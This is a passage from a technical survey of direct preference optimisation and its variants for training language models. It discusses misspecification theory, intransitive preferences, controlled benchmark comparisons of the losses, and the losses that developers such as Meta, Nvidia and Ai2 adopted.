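DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can give any response any probability, independently of all the others. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can express only some policies. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when the policy that matches the true reward is not among them, DPO finds the nearest reward function that the model can express. Distance is measured by weighting each pair of responses by the number of times the dataset compares it, so the result depends on which comparisons were collected.

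Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. Raising A's probability therefore always lowers B's. The table shows the example worked out for β = 1, with unlimited data and no wrong labels.

| Training | θ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
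| None | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | −0.5 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the correct reward | −1 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that A beats C by one point. It can only express this by raising θ, which makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. The starting policy gives every response a one-in-three chance, so poor coverage is not the cause. Using another function of the margin would not help, because A wins most of its comparisons with C and any f that slopes downward at zero would therefore raise θ. More comparisons between A and B or a larger policy class would help.

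Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the score of every response in the dataset. These numbers absorb the part of the reward the policy can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing the part it can. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPO-Positive and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

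That is a large gain, but it doesn't show that a small policy class limited DPO's performance, because the extra numbers could also offset the effect of mislabelled pairs. The general theory holds only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, but developers often set β to 0.1.

RLHF has the opposite weakness. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and training DPO on freshly sampled responses does not always close the gap. If only the reward model is too small, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. This second case is realistic, since InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, had 175 billion parameters while its reward model had 6 billion. If both are too small, either method can do better.

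Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model has a further advantage when data is limited. They construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, whereas DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. The reward model has this advantage only if its training method is designed to find a few relevant features.

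Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, reaches a similar conclusion through controlled experiments. Iterative versions of DPO, which repeatedly generate and label new responses, usually beat training on a fixed dataset. Zhang finds that a key reason is the separate preference model that labels the responses.

### Preferences that no score can represent

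Gopalan and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study preferences for which it fails. Let L(A, B) be the log-odds that A beats B. If every response has a score, L(A, B) is the difference between two scores, and the differences cancel around any triangle:

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

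Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that some set of scores fits the preferences exactly if the sum is zero for every three responses to a prompt.

| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Sum around the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 |

The third row is a cycle, in which C usually beats A. No scores fit the second row either, even though people rank A over B over C quite consistently. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84.5% of the time.

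When preferences fail the test, the increase in loss can be very small. In the second row, the best scores give probabilities of 64%, 64% and 76%, which puts all three pairs in the right order. The average logistic loss is only 0.008 above the lowest possible value of 0.611. In the cycle, no scores can order all three pairs correctly. DPO does best by giving all three responses the same score, which makes every probability 50% and the loss 0.082 above the minimum.

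Wills and colleagues use this sum to bound the logistic loss. Let I be its square, averaged over random triples of responses. A sufficiently flexible model can bring the loss to within about I/24 of the minimum. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ, the loss must stay at least δ²I/6 above the minimum, however large the model. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound is 25 times the lower one, so the theory shows that some excess loss is unavoidable but gives only a loose estimate of how much.

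The bounds apply to the loss on comparisons, not to the quality of the policy's responses. Through the loss, they also limit how often the policy fails to raise the preferred response's likelihood relative to the other's. A policy can do well on that measure while both responses become less likely, so the measure would not detect likelihood displacement. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences, the case that motivated IPO, because their log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimate of I to future work, and it would be hard to obtain from most preference datasets because they have one label per pair.

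IPO's derivation does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but IPO still gives each response a single score, based on its average chance of winning. In the cycle all three averages are equal, so the responses would tie. To represent the cycle, a designer has to replace the score with a model that takes both responses as input, as Tang and colleagues recommend. The training goal then has to change too, since there is no longer a score to maximize. One candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

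## Controlled comparisons: how the variants rank under equal conditions

Tang and colleagues found that six losses of the form f(βρ) performed about equally well over a range of β. KTO, ORPO and SimPO lie outside that family, so ranking them requires a direct comparison in which every loss gets the same starting model, training data and amount of tuning. Few published comparisons meet all three conditions, and those that come close rank the losses in different orders.

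### The rivals in SimPO's own table

Researchers who propose a loss have a reason to tune it well but little reason to favour one of its rivals over another, so their tables are more reliable for ranking the rivals than for measuring the new loss's lead over them. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight older losses, whose length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
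|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| RRHF | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |

Only R-DPO outscored DPO, by 0.5 to 2.3 points on three of the four models. The other six losses scored below DPO on every model. Meng and colleagues remark that many variants show no advantage over standard DPO.

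The ranking changes with the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral Instruct model scored 16.3% with DPO, and five of the other losses did better. CPO scored highest at 22.6%, ahead even of SimPO at 21.0%. CPO's long responses may have helped, since Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

Meng and colleagues searched four learning rates for every loss, which is more tuning than baselines usually get. But they tried three values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. If they ran every combination, they tested 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO. The best of 48 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 12, but only by about 0.6 points if the noise in each run is about one point. Unequal tuning of this kind can't account for SimPO's lead of four to six points over DPO.

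### Rankings on other tasks

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, found a different ranking. They trained a Mistral 7B SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, and tested the results on 13 benchmarks. KTO came first on everything except MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and did especially well on GSM8K. On MMLU the four losses scored between 59.1% and 59.9%, all below the 60.9% of an SFT model.

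All four losses scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. Saeidi and colleagues infer that preference training needs little data after SFT. The models trained on more data may also have been over-optimised. In that case, a comparison on the full dataset partly measures how quickly models deteriorate under each loss.

DPO came first in a comparison by Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) in *PORT*. They took correct solutions to GSM8K training problems and made each rejected step by replacing the digits in a correct step with random digits. The table gives Falcon2 11B's accuracy on the GSM8K test problems.

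| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7 |
| SFT | 55.4 |
| DPO | 58.9 |
| IPO | 56.4 |
| ORPO | 55.4 |
| KTO | 54.6 |

With 1,319 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so DPO's lead over IPO could be chance. The tuning, which Lahlou and colleagues describe as extensive, also favoured DPO. IPO and KTO kept the learning rate chosen for DPO, although KTO usually needs a higher one. ORPO did best at 10⁻⁸, the lowest learning rate they tried, which barely changes a model. Its accuracy was within 0.01 points of the SFT model's, so the experiment hardly tested ORPO. They also chose settings by accuracy on the test problems, which makes the winning scores higher than they would be on new problems.

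Lahlou and colleagues cite Saeidi and colleagues' study as earlier evidence that DPO outperforms its variants. That study had in fact put KTO first.

The comparison with the most training runs is by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The paper counts sixteen algorithms in one place and seventeen in another, and its table of win rates lists eighteen. Eleven of those eighteen are reinforcement-learning or sampling methods rather than direct preference losses.

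A 7-billion-parameter model compared each trained model's responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates, including the one for REINFORCE, an algorithm that is older and simpler than PPO.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogue data |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
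| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, although on dialogue it did no better than chance against the SFT model. They estimate that the judge was right about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that was always better would win only 70% of comparisons, and a true difference of 10 points would shrink to 4. Sampling 200 prompts adds a standard error of more than 3 points, so the table can reveal only large differences.

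Their DPO also differs from the published method. It collected new preferences during training, so its lead over KTO may come from fresher data. Its best β was 0 on two of the three tasks. With β = 0 the published loss is constant and gives no training signal, so β must have had a different role in their implementation.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reports the most carefully tuned comparison. It compares four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that it classes as pointwise: APO-zero, Cal-DPO, Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) and Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT). NCA treats each response as a separate classification problem, while ASFT raises the odds of the preferred response and independently lowers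 those of the rejected one.

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral models with SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of generated conversations, and then with preference training on UltraFeedback. In further tests, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries and Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics problems. They tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates, and reported the best combination. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, they gave SimPO a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of γ to β, and they skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO because scores were already falling at the rates above it. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

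The best β for DPO was 0.003 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 with Mistral 7B. Both are far below the common default of 0.1 and below 0.01, the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried. DPO may therefore have been under-tuned even in comparisons that included a careful hyperparameter search. Gorbatovski and colleagues also point out that Saeidi and colleagues kept β fixed.

### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

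ORPO had no β and no separate SFT stage, so Gorbatovski and colleagues had to adapt it before comparing it with the other losses. They tested the adaptation by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, using the preferred responses for SFT. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| ORPO in one stage, as published | 14.8 | 8.4 |
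| SFT, then the whole ORPO loss | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Moving SFT into its own stage raised ORPO from 14.8% to 24.1%, which matches DPO within the margin of error. In the middle row, a separate SFT stage did not help while the SFT term stayed in the loss, so the gain came from removing that term during preference training. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to combine SFT and preference training, but in this test combining them lowered its score.

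Adding a β to the odds-ratio term and tuning it gave ORPO another 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the main comparison, and gave ASFT 8.3. After both changes, ORPO kept little of its published form except the odds ratio. On Reddit summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, so comparing methods at their default settings can be very misleading.

The separate SFT stage can work with much less data. When it used only 5% to 10% of the UltraChat data, the losses still reached at least 95% of their full-data scores.

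### Pairwise against pointwise losses

The table gives Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Pairwise loss | Score | Pointwise loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, and did so again on both benchmarks with Mistral 7B. The differences among the pairwise losses are about as large as the confidence intervals, which extend nearly 2 points either way. The gap between the two groups also held on AlpacaEval 2 when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each loss's three best settings on the 8B model, so it doesn't depend on one lucky setting for each loss.

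A permutation test of the separation compared all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. With the 8B model, the division into pairwise and pointwise losses gave the largest gap on every metric, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value possible with 70 groupings. The p-value depends only on this division ranking first, so it would be the same whether the gap was a tenth of a point or 20 points. The test also cannot show which shared trait made the pointwise losses worse. Cal-DPO does not fit the division cleanly, because it contains a complete DPO term.

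Matched pairs of losses are better evidence. ORPO and ASFT both score a response by its odds, but ORPO compares the scores of the two responses and reached 20.9%, while ASFT treats them separately and reached 13.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise losses from the scores used in AlphaPO and f-DPO, and the pairwise version did better both times. By contrast, the choice between log-ratios and odds made no consistent difference.

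Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation starts from the average score of all responses to a prompt, which they call the prompt's bias. Suppose the preferred response has a score of 3 after scaling by β and the rejected one has a score of 2, so the pair is already in the right order. DPO pushes the two scores apart with equal weights of 0.27, which leaves their average unchanged. ASFT raises the preferred score with a weight of only 0.05 and lowers the rejected one with a weight of 0.88, because its loss pushes the rejected score below zero. Most of the step therefore goes into lowering the scores for this prompt. They argue that this uses up capacity that the model could use for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

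On their account, the waste matters only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. It does little harm to a model with capacity to spare, and a model that is too small for the task can't learn the hard pairs with either kind of loss. This would explain why the losses showed no clear separation with Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, and why models trained with nearly all the losses won more than 90% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, with APO-zero slightly ahead.

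Experiments on toy problems and measurements on real data support the account, but Gorbatovski and colleagues judged which tasks were intermediate after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to train a much larger model on UltraFeedback, where the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses should close if the account is right. In mathematics tests with Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, pairwise losses still matched or beat pointwise ones.

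This finding complicates the reasoning behind several earlier variants. Cal-DPO, for example, added pointwise terms to prevent likelihood displacement, which pairwise losses permit, but the pairwise losses produced better responses on these chat benchmarks.

### Twenty losses and one hundred runs

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, covered more variants than any comparison above. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with 20 losses, including DPO, on preference pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems. Each loss had five runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the data. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for some of the losses.

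| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 |
| Robust DPO | 50.9 | 2.1 | +1.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7 | 1.9 | +1.0 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | |
| APO | 48.1 | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 |
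| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 |

When a study makes 19 comparisons with DPO, about one will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all the losses are equally good. Li therefore applied the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the threshold by 19 to require p below 0.0026. No loss did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and that further work on the loss would bring negligible gains.

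### What five seeds can detect

A result that fails to reach significance supports this conclusion only if the experiment could have detected a useful improvement. Take a typical standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. With five runs per loss, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2 · √(2/5), or about 1.26 points. The strict threshold and the small number of runs mean that an observed difference has to exceed about 4.3 standard errors, or 5.5 points. The chance of passing the test depends on the true difference:

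| True difference | Approximate chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% |
| 2 points | 4% |
| 4 points | 25% |
| 6 points | 65% |
| 7 points | 80% |

The design is unlikely to detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. Li states that it has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but that would take about 120 runs of each loss.

The data therefore do not establish that ORPO's 4.1-point lead is real, but they do not show that the effect is zero either. Without the correction for 19 comparisons, the lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Developers would welcome an improvement in the upper half of that range, but the data are just as compatible with a lead too small to matter.

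The order of the averages also has a pattern that Li's categories do not capture. Five of the six best losses (ORPO, DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO, CPO and Self-Play Preference Optimization) contain a term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. Plain SFT on correct solutions scored higher still, at 54.4%, in a separate set of runs. This agrees with Pang and colleagues' finding that imitation helps when the preferred response is a verified solution. However, the pattern was noticed after the fact, and APO does not fit it if Li ran the version that raises the preferred response.

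It is also unclear what the spread between seeds measures. Li found that a programming error had kept the data in the same order for every seed, then fixed it and repeated some of the runs. In the 20-loss experiment, Li reports that twelve loss functions ended with the same training loss on all five seeds, yet accuracy varied between seeds for every loss function. Identical training should have produced identical models. In the corrected runs, DPO's standard deviation over three seeds was 0.6 points instead of 2.3.

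### Untuned losses and doubtful labels

Li did not tune the losses separately and reports using each method's published default settings, but the SimPO settings differ from the published ones. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues had used β between 2.0 and 2.5.

At β = 2 and γ = 0.5, SimPO requires a lead of 0.25 in average log-probability (γ/β), so the preferred response's typical token has to be 1.28 times as probable as the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, the required lead rises to 5 and the ratio to 148. Since no probability can exceed 1, the rejected response's typical token would need a probability below 0.7%, even though many of those tokens are ordinary words and digits that are also needed in correct answers.

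A low β also means that SimPO's gradient shrinks much less once the model has learned a pair. When the preferred response leads by 1 in log-probability per token, the gradient weight is 0.18 at β = 2 but still 0.60 at β = 0.1. At the lower value, the loss behaves much like unlikelihood training, which produced degenerate text in the original DPO experiments. The 11.5-point deficit is probably due more to the low β than to SimPO itself, though only a run at the recommended β could confirm this.

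Some of the losses may also differ from the published ones whose names they carry. Four of Li's descriptions do not match:

| Name | Li's description | Published loss |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | Online DPO | DPO with an offset, a required lead that depends on how much better the preferred response is |
| EXO | Exponentiated gradient | Efficient exact optimisation, which Spangher and colleagues call Exact Preference Optimization |
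| DPOP | Preference-weighted optimisation | DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability |
| RDPO | Robust divergence penalty | R-DPO, which adds a term for response length |

The label "online" is also inconsistent with the study's design, because training used pairs collected beforehand for all 20 losses. The code, which Li has released, may still be correct even though the description is wrong. Until someone checks it, these four rows are weak evidence about the published losses.

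Li also lists Cal-DPO among the losses with pathological training, because its loss ended between 10 and 45. At β = 0.1, the loss in the published formula starts at about 50.7, since each of its two squared terms is initially 25. If Li used that formula, the final losses show ordinary progress.

### The reversal at 7 billion parameters

SimPO went from worst to best when Li switched to the 7-billion-parameter model. The two accuracy columns come from the same answers. Strict scoring accepts an answer only if it is in the expected format, while flexible scoring extracts a number from the text.

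| Training | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO ranks first only under strict scoring. Under flexible scoring, it drops to fourth and DPO ranks first. Li acknowledges that formatting contributes to this change in ranking and suggests that models trained without a reference model learn the format more easily.

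The 7B runs don't establish that SimPO is better than DPO at that size. SimPO's lead under strict scoring is 2 points, and sampling 1,319 problems gives each score a standard error of about 1 point. Because of the programming error, the 7B runs weren't actually repeated with different seeds either. They do show that the ranking at 1.5 billion parameters doesn't carry over, since the same SimPO settings no longer ruined the model.

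The 7B runs changed the training method as well as the scale. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters, but lacked the hardware to train all the weights at 7 billion.

Li summarises the study by ranking three influences on scores: model size (about 50 points), the kind of training (about 10) and the loss (about 1). The figure for the loss is hard to reconcile with the results. Under strict scoring, the four preference losses at 7B differ by up to 5.6 points, and in the corrected 1.5B runs, DPO, IPO and KTO differ by up to 3.2.

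On tests other than GSM8K, the losses performed almost identically. Five of the 1.5B models, including one trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning, scored within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average was within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. Training on GSM8K hardly affected those abilities, whichever loss was used, so these tests could not have shown which loss was better.

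### The parallel with GANs and metric learning

Li compares the result with earlier work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which an image generator learns by trying to fool a second network. Researchers had proposed many alternative losses for GANs. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues (2018) tested several with the same large budget for searching over settings and random restarts. Most reached similar scores, and none was consistently better than the original non-saturating loss.

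A second parallel comes from metric learning, where losses train a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) trained the same network with old and new losses, tuning each loss separately. The newer losses did only slightly better than the much older contrastive and triplet losses, although published papers had reported large gains. Musgrave and colleagues also criticised choosing settings on test data, a practice also used in Lahlou and colleagues' comparison.

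The preference losses resemble both cases in that no loss wins consistently:

| Comparison | Model and test | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Base, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, DPO, ORPO, KTO, IPO |
| Saeidi and colleagues | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | KTO, ahead of DPO, IPO and CPO |
| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2 11B, GSM8K | DPO, IPO, ORPO, KTO |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B, dialogue | DPO, KTO, IPO |
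| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard | SimPO, ORPO, IPO, DPO |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | ORPO, IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K, strict | SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO |

The analogy supports Li's inference less well, because Lucic and colleagues and Musgrave and colleagues tuned every loss before concluding that the differences were small, while Li tuned none. Gorbatovski and colleagues' method is closer to that of Lucic and Musgrave. Their study found small differences among pairwise losses but a consistent gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on the 7B and 8B models, so equal tuning did not make every design choice irrelevant.

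Some DPO variants are useful even if they only tie with DPO, whereas GAN and metric-learning losses competed mainly on the quality of their results. For example, a developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can use KTO but not DPO, so KTO is worthwhile for that developer even if it never scores higher.

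## Observed use: which losses model developers adopted

Developers who release a model must choose one loss, and many explain why in a technical report. Their choice shows that the loss worked well enough for a model they cared about, often at a larger scale than in academic comparisons. It is weaker evidence that the loss was the best available, because developers also favour losses they know and already have code for.

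### How DPO became the default

DPO took several months to catch on. Lambert recalls that people didn't find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023. Two models from that autumn, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, used plain DPO and led to a wave of open research on preference training.

The settings soon became a convention. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which had built Tülu 2, released its first OLMo model in February 2024. According to *OLMo* (2024), the developers chose their SFT settings through small pilot experiments but followed Tülu 2 for DPO, using β = 0.1 and three epochs.

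### Changes in Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Two large releases in mid-2024 changed the plain loss to fix problems the developers had seen in their own runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made for Llama 3, a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. Meta removed formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the loss. These tokens occur in both responses of a pair, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once, and models trained with them in the loss sometimes repeated themselves at the end or stopped abruptly. Meta also added Pang and colleagues' likelihood term, which it weighted at 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep preferred responses from losing probability. The paper does not compare benchmark scores with and without either change.

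The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. Meta still trained a reward model, which it used to pick the best of several generated responses for SFT.

Nvidia saw likelihood displacement too. In DPO runs for Nemotron-4 340B, preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, even when the preferred ones were good. Long training also tended to raise one benchmark score while lowering another. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nvidia addressed these problems by adding an SFT term to DPO and then training the model for three more rounds with a new loss, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO).

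RPO uses a reward model's estimate of how much better the preferred response is. If g is the difference between the two rewards, RPO pulls βρ towards g, whereas DPO pushes βρ up without limit. Nvidia's chosen measure of distance makes RPO equal, apart from a constant, to conservative DPO with a separate ε for each pair:

ε = 1 − σ(g)

A reward difference of 0.5 gives ε = 0.38, and a difference of 3 gives ε = 0.05. The policy learns little from near-ties, so training does not sharply lower the probability of a good response that narrowly lost. This avoids the weakness of a single ε for the whole dataset. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later presented RPO as a general framework that includes DPO.

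The table shows scores after each stage. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Stage | MT-Bench | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.99 | 87.9 | 66.5 | 61.4 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 7.90 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

DPO barely changed the model, while the first round of RPO raised IFEval by 16.5 points. But that round also had 300,000 pairs to DPO's 160,000, less strict filtering, a better starting model and a wider search over β. The table doesn't include a DPO run on the same 300,000 pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the loss.

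### Tülu 3 and length-normalised DPO

When developing Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Ai2 reconsidered its inherited settings. It trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with several methods and averaged the results over a wide range of benchmarks (*Tulu 3*, 2024).

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no further training | | 55.7 | 55.7 |
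| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, so Ai2 adopted it. The evidence that normalisation itself caused the improvement is weak. The best length-normalised run lasted one epoch. With the same learning rate and β but three epochs, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, below plain DPO's 55.2. Ai2 tested plain DPO only with three epochs, and a shorter run might have improved it as much.

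SimPO made the checkpoint worse at both settings, although Meng and colleagues had used similar settings. The results may differ because Ai2's average included mathematics, factual knowledge and safety, while SimPO's best published results came from chat benchmarks. The SimPO paper used length-normalised DPO only as a control, but developers in these reports adopted it more often than SimPO.

Other settings mattered at least as much as the loss. With Tülu 3's final data for the 70-billion-parameter model, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average score from 71.1 to 74.4. With another data mix, the higher rate worked better.

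Training time and tuning effort also influenced Ai2's choice of DPO. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Ai2 had not tuned the reward model and thought PPO could improve with more work, but it preferred to spend its effort on quick DPO experiments. It also ran the reference model before training to save GPU memory, which removes much of the practical advantage of losses such as SimPO and ORPO that need no reference model.

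### Olmo 3 and faults treated without a new loss

Ai2 kept length-normalised DPO, with β = 5, for its Olmo 3 models in late 2025, but put more effort into the preference pairs than into the formula. For the models that reason at length before answering, it took each preferred response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. It expected the gap in quality between the two responses to matter more than the quality of either one.

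A test with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025) supports this. The SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The preferred responses were no longer good enough to imitate, but the model could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones. The likelihood term in Llama 3's loss would probably have hurt performance here, since it trains the model to imitate those same preferred responses. This fits D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' warning that the right loss depends on whether the preferred responses are better than the model's own.

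Preferred responses tended to be longer, and the trained models became wordy even though the loss divides by length. For its chat models, Ai2 dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7-billion-parameter model was better after the reinforcement learning that followed. The developers suggest that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed in that stage.

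Over-optimisation also persisted. Scores peaked and then declined, and the amount of preference data at which they peaked differed between tasks. Ai2 treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune and stopped training early. It thus changed the data and the length of training to address two of the faults that had motivated new losses.

SmolLM3, a small model that Hugging Face released in July 2025, reportedly used Anchored Preference Optimization. *Olmo 3* and Lambert both list SmolLM3 simply as a DPO model. If summaries often use "DPO" this loosely, a count of models "trained with DPO" will overstate how many used the original loss.

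### Losses as library options

Most developers choose an existing loss rather than write one from scratch. Hugging Face's DPO trainer accepts 15 values for its loss_type setting. The default, "sigmoid", is the original DPO loss. Others include the hinge loss, IPO, robust DPO, both versions of Anchored Preference Optimization, length-normalised DPO and DiscoPOP. Users can also combine losses and set their weights. For example, adding the SFT loss to DPO with a weight of 0.2 gives a loss close to Llama 3's, except that Llama 3's also omits formatting tokens.

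This makes a new variant very easy to try once the library includes it. A researcher can change one word, train again on the same data and add a row to a table of baselines. The other settings keep their defaults unless the researcher changes them too, so a loss that needs a different β can look much worse than it is. Hugging Face has started to address this with a *Paper Index* of configurations for reproducing the settings of particular papers.

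Defaults also spread between libraries. *DPOLoss* in PyTorch's torchtune library and the training code from the chip maker Cerebras are both based on Hugging Face's implementation. Both set β to 0.1 and describe 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. Nvidia searched between 0.0003 and 0.003 for Nemotron-4's DPO stage, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values were similarly low, so a developer who stays within the documented range would not try any of these values.

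A loss's inclusion in a library is also poor evidence that developers use it. All three libraries offer the hinge loss and IPO, but none of the released models described here was trained with either.

### The move to checkable rewards

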